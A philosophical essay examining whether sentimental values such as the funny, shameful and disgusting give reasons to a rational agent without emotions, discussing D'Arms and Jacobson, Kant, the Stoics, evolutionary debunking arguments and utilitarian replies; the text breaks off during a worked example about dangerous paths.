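# Are emotion-based values merely human? What they could mean to a rational agent without emotions

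## What the question asks

Sentimental values are values that people understand through a particular emotion, as they understand the funny through amusement, the shameful through shame, and the disgusting through disgust. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson use the term for a class of values that they think their colleagues neglect. Their theory is a form of sentimentalism. *Two Arguments for Sentimentalism* (D'Arms 2005) describes the core of sentimentalism as the idea that evaluative concepts, or the properties they pick out, depend in some way on what humans feel. If they do, a rational being without those feelings might have no reason to care about the values, which could suggest that they are merely human and have no authority beyond our species.

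Suppose a dinner guest reasons perfectly and feels nothing. It has goals and keeps its beliefs in line with the evidence, but nothing has ever amused it. Someone tells a joke, the others laugh, and one of them tells the guest that the joke was funny. The guest might then be able to do at least four things.

1. It might predict who will laugh. This takes data about humans and a good model of them, and perhaps no sense of humour at all.
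2. It might apply the word "funny" correctly to jokes it has never heard. That is harder, because people laugh at weak jokes and sit stony-faced through good ones, so even a perfect forecast of laughter would get some jokes wrong.
3. It might have a use of its own for the concept, some purpose in sorting remarks into the funny and the unfunny that would remain if it never met a human again.
4. It might have a reason to seek out funny things or protect them: to come to another dinner for the jokes, or to mind when the last copy of a comic novel burns.

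Only two things count as *inherent interest*, a reason to care that doesn't depend on some further goal: having a use for the concept, and having a reason to seek or protect the thing. Prediction and correct classification could be very useful to a visitor that trades with humans or wants to be invited back. A visitor might pay comedians a salary because cheerful humans sign contracts faster. It would then be protecting funny things, but its interest in them wouldn't be inherent, because its reason would be to get contracts signed faster.

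People easily confuse these abilities. They may infer that the visitor appreciates jokes because it could pass any test of comic judgement, or that it can't know what "funny" means because it would never cross the road for a joke. Both inferences need an argument. For the second, Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, draws on the philosopher John McDowell's idea that nobody grasps a concept such as "shameful" without having at least partly taken on the values and practices that give the concept its point. If that is right, classifying and caring can't be separated, and the visitor can do neither. The two look more separable in an example D'Arms gives his interviewer, Scarantino (2016), in *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*. He describes a rational, emotionless alien who finds the human concept of danger puzzling, and this alien chiefly lacks a use for the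 concept.

### What the neighbour claimed

A woman who has been awake for thirty hours hears a very good joke and is too tired to be amused. The joke is still funny and still merits amusement. Philosophers say that amusement would be *fitting* here, meaning that if she were amused, she would be seeing the joke as it really is.

People can also be amused by things that aren't funny. D'Arms imagines a party guest who is sincerely amused by the boss's joke and realises afterwards that it was weak. The amusement was useful because it pleased the boss, but it wasn't fitting. Moral objections to laughing don't settle whether a joke is funny either. When someone makes a cutting joke at a friend's expense, loyalty may be a good reason not to laugh, but the joke may still be funny. *Rational Sentimentalism* (2022), the book in which D'Arms and Jacobson set out their theory, accordingly treats the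 shameful as what makes shame fitting, not as whatever causes shame.

The neighbour said that amusement was merited, which is a claim about reasons, so one can ask whose reasons they are. If "funny" only meant "makes most humans laugh", the visitor could learn all there was to know from a survey, and nobody would wonder whether it had a reason to care about the resulting statistic.

The nature of fittingness is much less clear. In a review of *Rational Sentimentalism* that shares the book's title, Olson (2023) agrees that finding something shameful involves more than noticing that it causes shame. But he complains that the book doesn't make clear what fittingness is or how anyone could know what is fitting. That seems a fair description of the state of the debate, and it matters most for anyone who wants to tell the visitor that it is missing something.

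A concept is *response-dependent* if explaining it requires mentioning someone's responses. On one popular but disputed view of colour, for example, to see a thing as red is to see it as the kind of thing that looks red to normal humans in suitable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) explains that McDowell and others treat value in a partly similar way, except that a valuable thing has to merit the response, not merely cause it.

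D'Arms and Jacobson hold that "funny" and "shameful" are response-dependent in this sense, and they explain the value in terms of the emotion. In *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, Berker (2025) challenges their claim that there is no response-independent account of when fear, pride or amusement is fitting. If Berker is right, the visitor might be able to work out what is funny without relying on amusement.

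### Source, object and application

Calling a value "merely human" can mean that it depends on human feelings, that it concerns only human welfare, or that it gives reasons only to humans.

Take a hiker who stands at the edge of a canyon in awe, and suppose that the canyon's value consists in its meriting awe. The value then has a human source, because the standard that the canyon meets is a standard for a human emotion. Its object is rock, river and light. The hiker isn't thinking of her own good, and she may want people to leave the canyon alone long after she and everyone she knows are dead. As for application, nothing so far settles whether the unfeeling visitor has any reason to keep its mining equipment out. (Awe is a slightly awkward example for D'Arms and Jacobson. It is absent from their provisional list of natural emotions, and Olson reports that they mention it as a state that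 may lack any distinctive goal or tendency to act. The distinction doesn't depend on their list.)

The opposite combination is also possible. A rationalist, meaning someone who thinks the authoritative values are those that reason alone can establish, might hold that reason forbids torturing human beings. That prohibition concerns humans but is not based on their feelings, and it binds the visitor as much as anyone.

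Environmental philosophers know the difference between source and object well, because many of them want to defend species that are of no use to anybody. Callicott, in *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, describes how Edwin Pister, a California fisheries biologist, fought to save the Devil's Hole pupfish, a thumb-sized desert fish that no angler would want. Colleagues kept asking Pister what good the fish was, and he eventually found that it worked to reply, "What good are you?" Callicott proposes that humans can value such a fish for what it is, whatever it does for them, even though he starts from the modern view that nothing would be valuable without valuers. He quotes Paul Taylor, who made the same point in an early essay, that humans must do the valuing and yet "the value so ascribed is not human value."

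"Intrinsic" and "anthropocentric" each have more than one meaning in this debate. Callicott calls the pupfish's value intrinsic because people value the fish for itself. *Valor intrínseco y valor extrínseco en ética ambiental* (2019), a paper in the Spanish journal *Isegoría*, reserves "intrinsic" for value that is independent of every relation to human beings. It denies that the environment has any such value, but argues that extrinsic value need not be instrumental. The two works seem to disagree less about the fish than their terms suggest. In the discussion of sentimental values, "anthropocentric" usually means that a value depends on human sentiments for its existence or its point, even if the thing valued is nonhuman, such as a canyon. Ben Mylius's *Three Types of Anthropocentrism* draws a related distinction between thought that relies on human senses and thought that asserts human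 superiority.

Sentimentalists themselves are not entirely clear about whom sentimental values apply to. According to the description of D'Arms and Jacobson's book at Schweitzer Online, these values provide practical reasons that apply to humans "if not to all rational agents". Yao reads the theory as giving reasons to "all (and only) normal human beings", which excludes a rational visitor without emotions, a case the description leaves more or less open.

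### A judge who laughs

The words "impartial", "dispassionate" and "universal" are also often confused. An impartial judge does not favour anyone because of who they are. A dispassionate agent has no emotions. A universal value gives reasons to every rational agent, whatever emotions it has, if any.

Being impartial is different from having no emotions. A judge at a comedy contest should not favor her nephew, but that standard doesn't require her to stop laughing. The visitor feels nothing, yet it could care only about its own mineral collection and take other people's minerals whenever it can.

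The best-known impartial judge in moral philosophy is full of feeling. Adam Smith, writing in the eighteenth century, proposed that people assess their own conduct by imagining how an impartial and well-informed spectator would react to it. This spectator has no stake in the affair, but enters into the resentment of those whom an action harms and the gratitude of those whom it helps, and the moral verdict rests on that shared feeling. David Hume's version asks people to set aside their own interests and take up a common point of view, from which they sympathise with those around the person they are judging. In both cases impartiality corrects the feelings and leaves them in place. (When the twentieth-century philosopher Roderick Firth listed the traits of an ideal observer, he entered "impartial" and "dispassionate" separately, and even so he left open whether the observer's moral reactions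 were sentiments.)

Impartiality doesn't guarantee universality either. According to Kauppinen's *Sentimentalism* (2012), Smith thought of the impartial spectator as an inner representative of mankind. That leaves out a rational agent that isn't human. Kauppinen adds that sentimentalists see no need for a moral law that binds all rational creatures.

"Universal" also has a weaker use that causes trouble. D'Arms calls sentimental values "universal human values", meaning that emotions such as shame and amusement occur in every culture, so every human being has a stake in what merits them, however much people disagree about the answer. In his 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Michael Smith points out that even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights covers only what human beings do to one another, and wouldn't apply to extraterrestrials however rational they were. He thinks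 the standpoint of reason does cover them, because from it we can assess every possible rational agent simply as a rational agent. A value could therefore be universal in D'Arms's sense without being universal in Michael Smith's.

### Which outsider?

The dinner guest has goals and no emotions. It fits Michael Smith's definition of a rational agent as one that can form beliefs in the light of the evidence and act to realise its desires. The definition doesn't mention emotions, and rational agents can differ greatly in what they want for its own sake. Smith's example is the desire for a certain flavour of ice cream, which someone may have, lack or give up without any failure of reason. So the guest might happen to want there to be jokes, but that wouldn't show that the funniness of jokes had given it a reason.

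An outsider with different emotions raises another problem. Michael Smith observes that typical humans can resist temptation by picturing their mother's disappointed face, and that this might do nothing for extraterrestrials who grew up without mothers. Such beings could still have rich emotional lives and sentimental values, built on feelings that humans have no name for. The worry is that they and humans would have nothing to argue about. *Response Dependence*, an essay on theories that tie morality to psychological responses, describes this as people talking past one another, and notes that it may also happen among humans, since responses vary between individuals, cultures and eras. If our values are merely human, the values of these other beings are limited to their kind in the same way.

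A pure calculator has neither feelings nor goals. It is indifferent to jokes, but also to its own survival, to the pupfish and to whether it finishes the calculation, so we can't learn anything about jokes in particular from its indifference. By Michael Smith's definition it isn't a rational agent, since it has no desires to realise. The dinner guest is the hard case because it does care about some things but may have no reason to care about jokes. Showing that the calculator is indifferent to jokes doesn't show whether the guest has a reason to care about them.

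Four positions compete over that case.

1. Sentimental values are merely human: they reflect the psychology of one species, and they are not genuine values even for us.
2. Sentimental values are genuine and give real reasons, but they give them to human beings alone.
3. Every value belongs to some kind of valuer, so the funny is no more parochial than whatever the visitor happens to care about.
4. Some things really do merit amusement, shame or awe, and an agent that cannot feel these emotions is missing something real.

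## The case that these values are merely human

The dinner guest has, it seems, no inherent interest in jokes. A rationalist can turn that observation into an argument against the value of jokes themselves:

1. A genuine value gives a reason to every rational agent.
2. A rational agent could exist without amusement, shame, disgust or any other human emotion.
3. Things that are funny, shameful or disgusting would give that agent no reason to act, apart from reasons that come from its other goals.
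4. So the funny, the shameful and the disgusting are not genuine values, or they are values only in a lesser sense.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it is hard to find a philosopher who defends all of them. Immanuel Kant demanded that reasons apply to every rational agent, though he was writing about moral laws and not values in general. Michael Smith's definition of a rational agent allows for one without emotions. D'Arms and Jacobson come close to granting that such an agent would have no reason to care, if Yao reads them correctly. They reject the conclusion because they think reasons for humans are sufficient, but Olson doubts that they are.

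On the stronger version of the conclusion, nothing is really funny, just as nobody is really a witch. On the weaker version, the joke is funny, but its being funny has about as much authority as a rule of etiquette. A person can know all the correct answers about where the fish fork goes without having any reason to care. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, the utilitarians Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) imagine Emily Post, the American authority on manners, protesting that weak moral reasons can't always outweigh the strongest reasons of etiquette. They expect her protest to persuade nobody. A rationalist who accepts the weaker version would expect a comedian's protest on behalf of humor to fail too.

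### Emotions as mistakes

The Stoics, a school of philosophers that began in Athens around 300 BC, defended something like the stronger conclusion without imagining a visitor. Cicero explained their theory to Roman readers in *Tusculan Disputations*, which he wrote in 45 BC, a few months after his daughter died. Much of the book is about grief.

The Stoics held that an emotion contains a judgement of value. Someone who is afraid judges that something bad is coming, and someone in distress judges that something bad has arrived. Desire and delight involve the matching judgements about good things. The Stoics also held that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. They thought it reasonable to prefer health, money and life to their opposites, but did not consider losing them, strictly, an evil. Together these claims imply that most ordinary emotions are errors. On this view, a merchant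 who dreads shipwreck mistakenly judges that drowning is an evil.

The sage, the perfectly wise person whom the Stoics used as their standard, makes no such errors. According to Cicero, the sage never feels grief, anger or pity. The sage has three calm states instead of the usual emotions, with reasonable wishing replacing desire, caution replacing fear, and joy replacing delight. Nothing replaces distress, because vice is the only real evil and the sage has no vices.

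A sage will still step back from the edge of a cliff, since staying alive is preferable. But the cliff doesn't merit fear, so if "dangerous" means "meriting fear", it isn't dangerous. This is more drastic than the numbered argument, because it leaves humans with no more reason to be afraid than the visitor has.

Amusement is harder to explain as a false judgement. The catalogue of emotions that Cicero passes on includes spite, boasting and several kinds of dread, but nothing that plainly corresponds to getting a joke. A person who laughs at a pun doesn't seem to believe that anything good has happened to her, so it isn't obvious what she has misjudged.

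Shame raises a different problem. Cicero reports that the Stoics' opponents said nature gave us distress for a good purpose, because people who can bear disgrace without pain can commit any crime they like. That shows only that distress is useful, and a useful emotion can still be mistaken, like the party guest's amusement at the boss's joke. Cicero himself raises a harder case. Socrates convinced the young aristocrat Alcibiades that, despite his noble birth, he was no better than any porter, and Alcibiades wept and begged Socrates to teach him virtue. His character was bad, and the Stoics agree that a bad character is an evil, so his distress seems to fit its object even by their standards. Greek lists of the sage's calm states include a kind of modesty, a caution about earning justified blame, so the Stoics kept part of what shame is about but dropped the pain.

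The Stoic theory depends on the claim that only virtue is good, which few people now accept. Anyone who thinks Cicero lost something good when his daughter died will think his grief was correct. For such a person, the other half of the theory, that emotions are judgments, helps the sentimentalist because it explains how an emotion can be correct.

### Laws for every rational being

Kant objected to basing morality on emotions because they belong to human beings in particular, not because he thought they were false judgements. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he begins from what he takes to be the ordinary idea of duty, that a command such as the one against lying binds all rational beings and not only humans. So what makes the command binding can't come from human nature or the circumstances of human life, and must come from "concepts of pure reason". For Kant, a precept that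 rests even in the smallest part on experience, "perhaps only as to its motive", may be a practical rule but is never a moral law. People still need experience to sharpen their judgement about which cases a law covers.

Kant returns to the point in the second part of the book, where he complains about popular moralists who mix a little human nature, a little happiness, some moral feeling and some fear of God. Observing human beings can only show what happens to hold for them, so it can't yield a law for rational beings as such. He also rules out deriving duty from special features of humanity, including its feelings and propensities, and even from any tendency peculiar to human reason. Such features can give a person a maxim, Kant's word for the policy on which someone acts, but not a law. "Do nothing shameful" would therefore fail as a law if the shameful were simply what merits human shame.

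Kant places humour among the things that can be replaced. In an ideal community of rational beings, he says, everything has either a price or a dignity, and anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve common human needs. Wit, a lively imagination and humour have what translators call a fancy price, because people value them as a matter of taste even when they meet no need. Keeping promises and being benevolent on principle have dignity, so nothing can replace them. On this scheme, the last copy of the comic novel might have an enormous fancy price, but some other delight could still make up for its loss.

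In Kant's system, the visitor's lack of feeling does not make it morally better, because what matters is whether it wills in accordance with the moral law. Kant remarks that cold-bloodedness makes a villain more dangerous and also "more abominable in our eyes".

Kant, in *Critique of the Aesthetic Power of Judgment*, sorts things by which beings they hold for. The agreeable, such as the pleasure of food to a hungry animal, holds for creatures without reason as well as for us. The beautiful holds only for human beings, because we are both animal and rational, and Kant says explicitly that being rational is not enough. He mentions spirits as an example of beings that would be rational without being animals. The good holds for every rational being. An unfeeling visitor is close to one of his spirits, so beauty would not hold for it. (Later in the work Kant treats jokes as nearer to the agreeable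 than to the beautiful, and gives the shaking of the body much of the credit for the pleasure of laughing.)

This supports only the milder version, though it looks like the numbered argument with its conclusion already drawn. Someone who says that Canary wine is agreeable will accept the correction "agreeable to me". But Kant says that someone who calls a building beautiful judges "not merely for himself, but for everyone", and that it would be ridiculous to call it "beautiful for me". So Kant accepts a kind of judgement that claims the agreement of all human beings about something that holds only for human beings. Such a judgement does more than report a private liking, but it is not a law for all rational beings. If the funny or the shameful belonged in the same class, they would not be illusions.

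Kant sharply separates beauty from reasons to act. Asked whether a palace is beautiful, he says, he might answer that he dislikes things built to be gaped at, or that on a desert island he wouldn't bother to wish for a palace if he already had a comfortable hut. Those answers would be beside the point, because judging a thing beautiful involves no interest in whether it exists. If he is right, a pure judgement of beauty gives even a human being no reason to keep the palace standing. Human beings would enjoy the palace and the visitor wouldn't, but they might have no more reason than the visitor to save it.

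### The consciences of bees

Charles Darwin gave rationalists a new reason to distrust human feeling. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he suggested that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher and utilitarian, replied that a superior bee would aspire to "a milder solution of the population question". He thought a sufficiently rational bee could overcome a conscience that merely suited the hive.

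Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned the same thought against realists, who believe in truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. She argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value, and that realists have to say how that influence is related to the independent truths. If they say there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were correct, like setting out for Bermuda, letting the wind and tides steer, and arriving. They might instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truths, but Street thinks biology has a better explanation. Ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not caring for children had any independent value.

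Sentimental values seem easy to challenge with this kind of reasoning. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks evolution prepared humans to respond to impurity with disgust and to cheating with anger. *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (Crisp, 2025) gives the standard example of the belief that incest is wrong, which may have arisen because marrying outside the family made societies more stable and genetic disorders rarer. If humans had evolved differently, they might feel disgust at other things or feel no disgust at all.

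That makes it easier to believe that a rational agent could lack our emotions, but it does much less to show that nothing is disgusting. Street's boat can miss Bermuda because the island's location doesn't depend on the wind. Sentimentalists don't think that what is disgusting is similarly independent of our disgust. If the disgusting is whatever merits human disgust, then the evolution of disgust helped determine what is disgusting, and it can't also have led us away from the truth about it. (Individual people can still get it wrong, as when someone gags at a perfectly good cheese.) Street herself concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. So the evolutionary argument threatens the view that our feelings reveal values wholly independent of us, which D'Arms and Jacobson don't hold.

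### The point of view of the universe

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolution discredits some value judgements but not others. As Hauskeller (2015) points out in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, their 2012 paper defends the objectivity of one ethical judgement in particular. This is Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence, that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view of the universe". Sidgwick thought reason revealed this principle. But he thought it just as rational to pursue one's own greatest good, and he never found a way to decide between the two when they conflict.

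De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to break the tie. They trust an intuition when it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, when other careful thinkers reach it independently, and when nobody can plausibly explain it as the product of evolution or another process that doesn't track the truth. Our preference for ourselves, our children and our allies fails the last test, because ancestors with that preference left more descendants. Those who sacrificed their own interests to help strangers would usually have left fewer. Natural selection therefore doesn't explain why people believe in universal benevolence, but reason might. The ability to reason benefited our ancestors, and a creature with that ability can also grasp truths that never helped anybody survive.

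If this is right, the visitor could work out that everyone's good counts equally. It would then have a reason to save the comic novel after all, because reading it makes people happy. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer are hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself. On their view, a feeble joke that delights a thousand people matters more than a fine one that delights ten, and a pill that produced the same pleasure would be just as good. The visitor could therefore protect human enjoyment while ignoring the difference between what amuses people and what merits amusement.

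Crisp doubted that the evolutionary argument supports benevolence over egoism. He argued that selection should produce creatures that care about themselves and their relatives, which is neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality. Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede part of this, citing the biologist J.B.S. Haldane's joke that he wouldn't die for his brother but would for two brothers or eight cousins. But they say that looking after oneself normally helps to pass on one's genes, while being kind to people outside one's group, which had no more than about 200 members for most of human evolution, normally doesn't. They call the argument "persuasive but not decisive", which seems about right because it rests on what selection would probably have favoured.

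The practical needs of social life, like natural selection, are a possible alternative to reason as an explanation. Hume thought that people take up the common point of view because they would constantly contradict one another if each praised and blamed from his own position. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Hume's people correct their feelings to solve this practical problem, not to match a standard independent of their responses. Something similar might explain part of the appeal of universal benevolence, since a large society of strangers needs shared ways of talking about what is good. Such a process doesn't track the truth, so by de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own test this explanation would count against the principle. The suggestion is speculative, and Hume's common point of view is a good deal narrower than the point of view of the universe.

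Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, makes a more damaging objection. He grants, for the sake of argument, that evolution explains partiality and doesn't explain universal benevolence. But a principle of weighing everyone's good equally doesn't specify what is good for anyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit this, and say that without a theory of well-being the principle is "empty of content". The obvious theory is that suffering is bad and happiness good. Yet Kahane thinks that hardly any belief is easier to explain by natural selection than the belief that pain is bad. He quotes Street, who asks readers to imagine how few descendants a creature would leave if it relished the sensation of its bones breaking. If an evolutionary origin discredits a mother's belief that she may favour her children, it should also discredit the belief that pain is bad.

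De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that reason independently supports the belief about pain, and that evolution happened to push us towards the truth. Kahane replies that the mother can say the same about favouring her children. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cannot put off the question of what is good for people until they have dealt with partiality. Concern for oneself would be useless to an animal that had no idea what was good for it, so selection must have favoured that concern together with some view about pain, pleasure and death.

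They briefly answer this worry in their 2012 paper. If every theory of well-being is open to an evolutionary explanation, they say, none has an advantage on that score. Kahane compares this to cult members who have been arguing about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they believe in his greatness only because the cult brainwashed them. They shouldn't conclude that all sides are level and resume the argument, because they no longer have any reason to think he is great.

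A few ideas about the good life might remain if emotion-based values were discarded. Kahane mentions ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths and celibate communion with God. But a utilitarianism that gave suffering no weight would horrify most utilitarians, including Singer.

Kahane's point is about what we would be justified in believing if we accepted the argument against partiality. He doesn't claim that suffering isn't bad, or that evolution could show that it isn't. He thinks we have to choose between two sets of views. In the first, values are objective and universal benevolence is true, but we have no grounds for thinking that pain is bad. In the second, values depend on our attitudes and pain is bad, but strict impartiality is very hard to defend. He expects many people to find the second far more attractive.

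This matters for jokes because the rationalist wanted to compare sentimental values with a value that doesn't depend on evolved feeling. Universal benevolence was the best candidate, but its content comes from what evolved creatures enjoy and suffer. Perhaps pain is special and gives a reason to any rational agent that understands it. If it isn't, the origins of amusement are no worse than those of the happiness that utilitarians want to maximise.

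### Why every rational agent?

The premise that a genuine value gives everyone a reason still needs support. Kant says it is "self-evident from the common idea of duty" that there must be a morality free of anything peculiar to human beings. This is fairly convincing about duty. People who tell a murderer that he ought not to have done it don't take it back on learning that he never felt pity, and it would be hard to blame him if he had no reason to stop. But nobody blames the dinner guest for not laughing, and a joke can be very funny without obliging anyone to do anything. So even if Kant is right about moral laws, the numbered argument needs a much wider claim, which his example of lying doesn't support.

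Consistency may not give the visitor a reason to seek out good jokes. If a good joke gives one person a reason to stay for another drink, it must give the same reason to anyone who is like her in the relevant ways, but having a sense of humour could easily be one of those ways. Every rational agent, including the visitor, could accept the principle that creatures with a sense of humour have reason to seek out good jokes, but this principle would not require the visitor to do anything.

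People may accept the premise because they think nobody should be able to get rid of a reason by getting rid of a feeling. Suppose a swindler takes a drug that removes his capacity for shame. His next swindle would clearly still be shameful. Sentimentalists can agree, because the swindle still merits shame, whatever he is able to feel. The case shows that a value shouldn't depend on one person's condition, but not that it must hold for beings who could never have felt the emotion.

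A rationalist could extend a thought experiment from Crisp, in which we visit two planets. The rational beings on one are prepared to sacrifice value for no reason, while those on the other are entirely unselfish and give up their own good for others. Crisp finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the wasteful beings, which inclines him to think that benevolence has a firmer basis in reason than self-interest does. One could add a third planet, whose inhabitants reason well and never find anything funny. We would have no grounds for calling them irrational, which is good evidence that rationality doesn't require an interest in comedy. The conclusion that comedy has no genuine value follows only if we also assume that rationality requires an interest in everything that has genuine value, which is the premise in question.

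For Kant, a person who acts from duty acts from respect for the moral law. He admits in a footnote to the *Groundwork* that respect is a feeling, though unlike other feelings, reason itself produces it. In his discussion of taste, he presents the agreeable, the beautiful and the good as three relations to "the feeling of pleasure and displeasure", and respect is the response to the good. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same passage that the good is valid for every rational being, since a being without any feeling of pleasure or displeasure could not have that relation to anything.

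Kant has a partial answer. He says a perfectly good will, such as God's, would fall under the laws of the good, but "ought" would be out of place because such a will already wants what the laws require. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he says that a being free of all sensibility can't have respect for the law. Respect, then, is how creatures with contrary inclinations experience the law, and the law would be valid without that feeling.

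Unlike God, the dinner guest has goals that can conflict with the moral law, and it can't feel respect. If it has no reason to obey the law unless it can feel respect, then morality depends on a capacity for feeling, and by the rationalist's own standard it isn't a genuine value either. Kant would surely say that the guest does have a reason to obey. But then an agent can have a reason without the feeling through which humans respond to it, and the rationalist can't infer that jokes give the guest no reason just because it is never amused. Kant could reply that the moral law comes from reason, while comic value comes from feeling. This is a fair reply, but it makes the guest's indifference to jokes irrelevant. The objection is then only that comic value comes from feeling, and the rationalist has yet to show why a genuine value couldn't come from feeling.

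## The case that they give reasons to humans alone

D'Arms and Jacobson think a genuine value can come from feeling. They grant that the funny and the shameful would give an emotionless agent no reason of its own, but they don't think a value has to give reasons to everybody. On their view, a shameful secret gives a human a real reason to feel ashamed and to keep it hidden, and the dinner guest need not be mistaken if it sees no point in doing either. They call such reasons *anthropocentric*, a word from the title of their earlier paper, *Anthropocentric constraints on human value* (Jacobson and D'Arms 2006). To defend this position, they have to explain how facts about what humans feel could make anything merit the feeling.

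### Thirteen emotions

The theory starts from psychology. Olson reports that the book provisionally lists thirteen *natural emotions*: fear, anger, disgust, contempt, shame, guilt, regret, envy, jealousy, pity, sorrow, joy and amusement. D'Arms and Jacobson think that people in every culture have these emotions and that no culture invented them. They identify each emotion by its goal and by the urgent behaviour that serves that goal. A frightened person wants to avoid a threat, and may flee, freeze, or kick and shout. An ashamed person feels socially inferior and wants to withdraw and to hide or get rid of the offending trait.

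The list of thirteen emotions may change as psychology does. D'Arms and Jacobson used pride as an example in their 2010 chapter "Demystifying Sensibilities", and D'Arms still mentioned it when Scarantino interviewed him in 2016, but it isn't on the list. Joy and sorrow are on the list even though, as Olson points out, D'Arms and Jacobson admit that it is hard to say what goal either has.

D'Arms and Jacobson identify an emotion by what it moves people to do, and can then use it to explain the value. The Stoics instead explained emotions in terms of values, and took fear to be a judgement that something bad is coming. But many people who are afraid of flying know that driving is riskier. If fear were a judgement, they would hold contradictory beliefs about the same flight. D'Arms also suspects that some theories of this kind are empty. The psychologist Richard Lazarus held that people feel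 guilty when they think they have transgressed a moral imperative. But perhaps nobody can explain what a moral transgression is except by calling it an act that merits guilt. If so, Lazarus's theory would be no more informative than saying that people are surprised by what they find surprising.

Sentimentalist definitions can be circular in the same way. If the disgusting is whatever merits disgust, and disgust is the response that disgusting things merit, we learn nothing about either. Benjamin Stanford (2013), in *How The Cognitive Penetrability Of Emotions Undermines Rational Sentimentalism*, reports that the philosopher David Wiggins accepted such a circle as harmless, since people explain the colour red in much the same way. D'Arms and Jacobson want to avoid the circle, so they need to identify disgust without mentioning the disgusting. The goals and urgent behaviour are supposed to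 make that possible.

This also gives people from different cultures something to disagree about. People in one culture may think it is shameful to back down from a fight, while people in another don't. If "shameful" meant "makes people around here ashamed", both could be right and there would be no dispute. D'Arms thinks they disagree about whether backing down merits shame, a feeling that brings an urge to withdraw and conceal. He also describes a gay teenager who has become convinced that there is nothing wrong with being gay, but who still feels deeply ashamed because his family and society condemn it. When the boy judges that his homosexuality isn't shameful, he can't be reporting his own feelings or those of his neighbours, because both conflict with his judgement.

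Someone may not laugh at a good joke because she is tired or has heard it ten times in a row. "Demystifying Sensibilities" deals with such cases by distinguishing a person's reactions from her *sensibility*, such as her sense of humour, the fairly stable part of her that explains many of those reactions. Robert Walker, in *Adducing Seminal Works of Korsgaard and Williams as Precedents*, explains that repetition and bad moods can stop someone from laughing without changing her sense of humour. She allows for the cause if she knows it, but may otherwise misjudge the joke.

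So people can be wrong about a joke by the standards of their own sense of humour, and it is a separate question whether that sense of humour is any good. D'Arms compares this to a cooling system. One can ask whether it keeps the room at the temperature on the dial, and whether the dial is set to the right temperature. He says he cares about both questions in his own case. He wants to be ashamed of what he thinks shameful, and to be right about what is shameful.

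### The moralistic fallacy

D'Arms and Jacobson call it the *moralistic fallacy* to infer that an emotion doesn't fit because there are moral reasons against feeling it. D'Arms gives the example of someone who has to clean a disfiguring wound on a young soldier. For the soldier's sake it would be better not to be disgusted, but that doesn't make the wound any less disgusting.

Envy can fit the situation, although people conclude from its ugliness that the envious person has made some error. When you envy a rival who wins an award, it seems to you that you are worse off, and that may be quite true. Anyone who wants to show that your envy is mistaken has to show that the award isn't bad for you. Moral reasons can also favour an emotion that doesn't fit. A child may need his parents' sincere admiration for a musical performance that isn't very admirable. According to Olson, the book also discusses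 a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. D'Arms and Jacobson think his guilt doesn't fit what he did, but that he is admirable for feeling it.

They separate the two kinds of assessment even for guilt, which looks like the most moral of emotions. Even if Agamemnon, the Greek king in the myth, was morally right to sacrifice his daughter for his fleet, they think guilt would still fit because he betrayed her. But Olson suggests that betraying one's daughter is always wrong in one respect, even when something more important outweighs it, and that guilt fits that part of the act. Guilt would then never fit an act that had nothing morally wrong with it.

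If D'Arms and Jacobson are right about the moralistic fallacy, something can be a value even when it conflicts with morality. This makes it easier to believe that comedy has some authority of its own, even if it lacks the kind Kant claimed for the moral law.

It can be hard to tell which remarks commit the fallacy. Yao takes up a case from the book in which Ben is ashamed of his parents because they were impoverished immigrants. Beth tells him that he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson say this is the wrong kind of reason, because it doesn't bear on whether his shame is accurate. Yao thinks Beth may have in mind an ethical outlook in which people's self-esteem should depend only on what they are responsible for. Someone with that outlook would see nothing shameful in Ben's situation. On this reading, Beth is talking about whether his shame is fitting, though she may be wrong.

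Yao's reading seems at least as natural as D'Arms and Jacobson's. They could accept it and still maintain that the fallacy is a fallacy, since no similar reading would help with the soldier's wound. But they would have to admit that ethical reflection sometimes helps to settle what merits shame. That matters later, because they rely on reflection to disqualify some human concerns and not others.

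### The alien and the cliff path

D'Arms's best-known argument for putting emotion first is about danger. You can choke on a cherry, and a madman can attack you in the street. If any chance of harm made a thing dangerous, it would be dangerous to eat cherries or leave the house, and the word "dangerous" would be useless. So a dangerous thing must be likely enough to cause a bad enough harm. D'Arms argues that we have no idea what "enough" means here until we remember that we are creatures who feel fear and think about when it makes sense.

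His rational, emotionless alien understands harm and probability as well as anyone does. Suppose that an accident on a walk would cost the walker 1,000 units of whatever the walker cares about. On the cliff path the chance of an accident is 1.0%, and on the forest path it is 0.9%. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability:

- Cliff path: 0.010 × 1,000 = 10 units
- Forest path: 0.009 × 1,000 = 9 units

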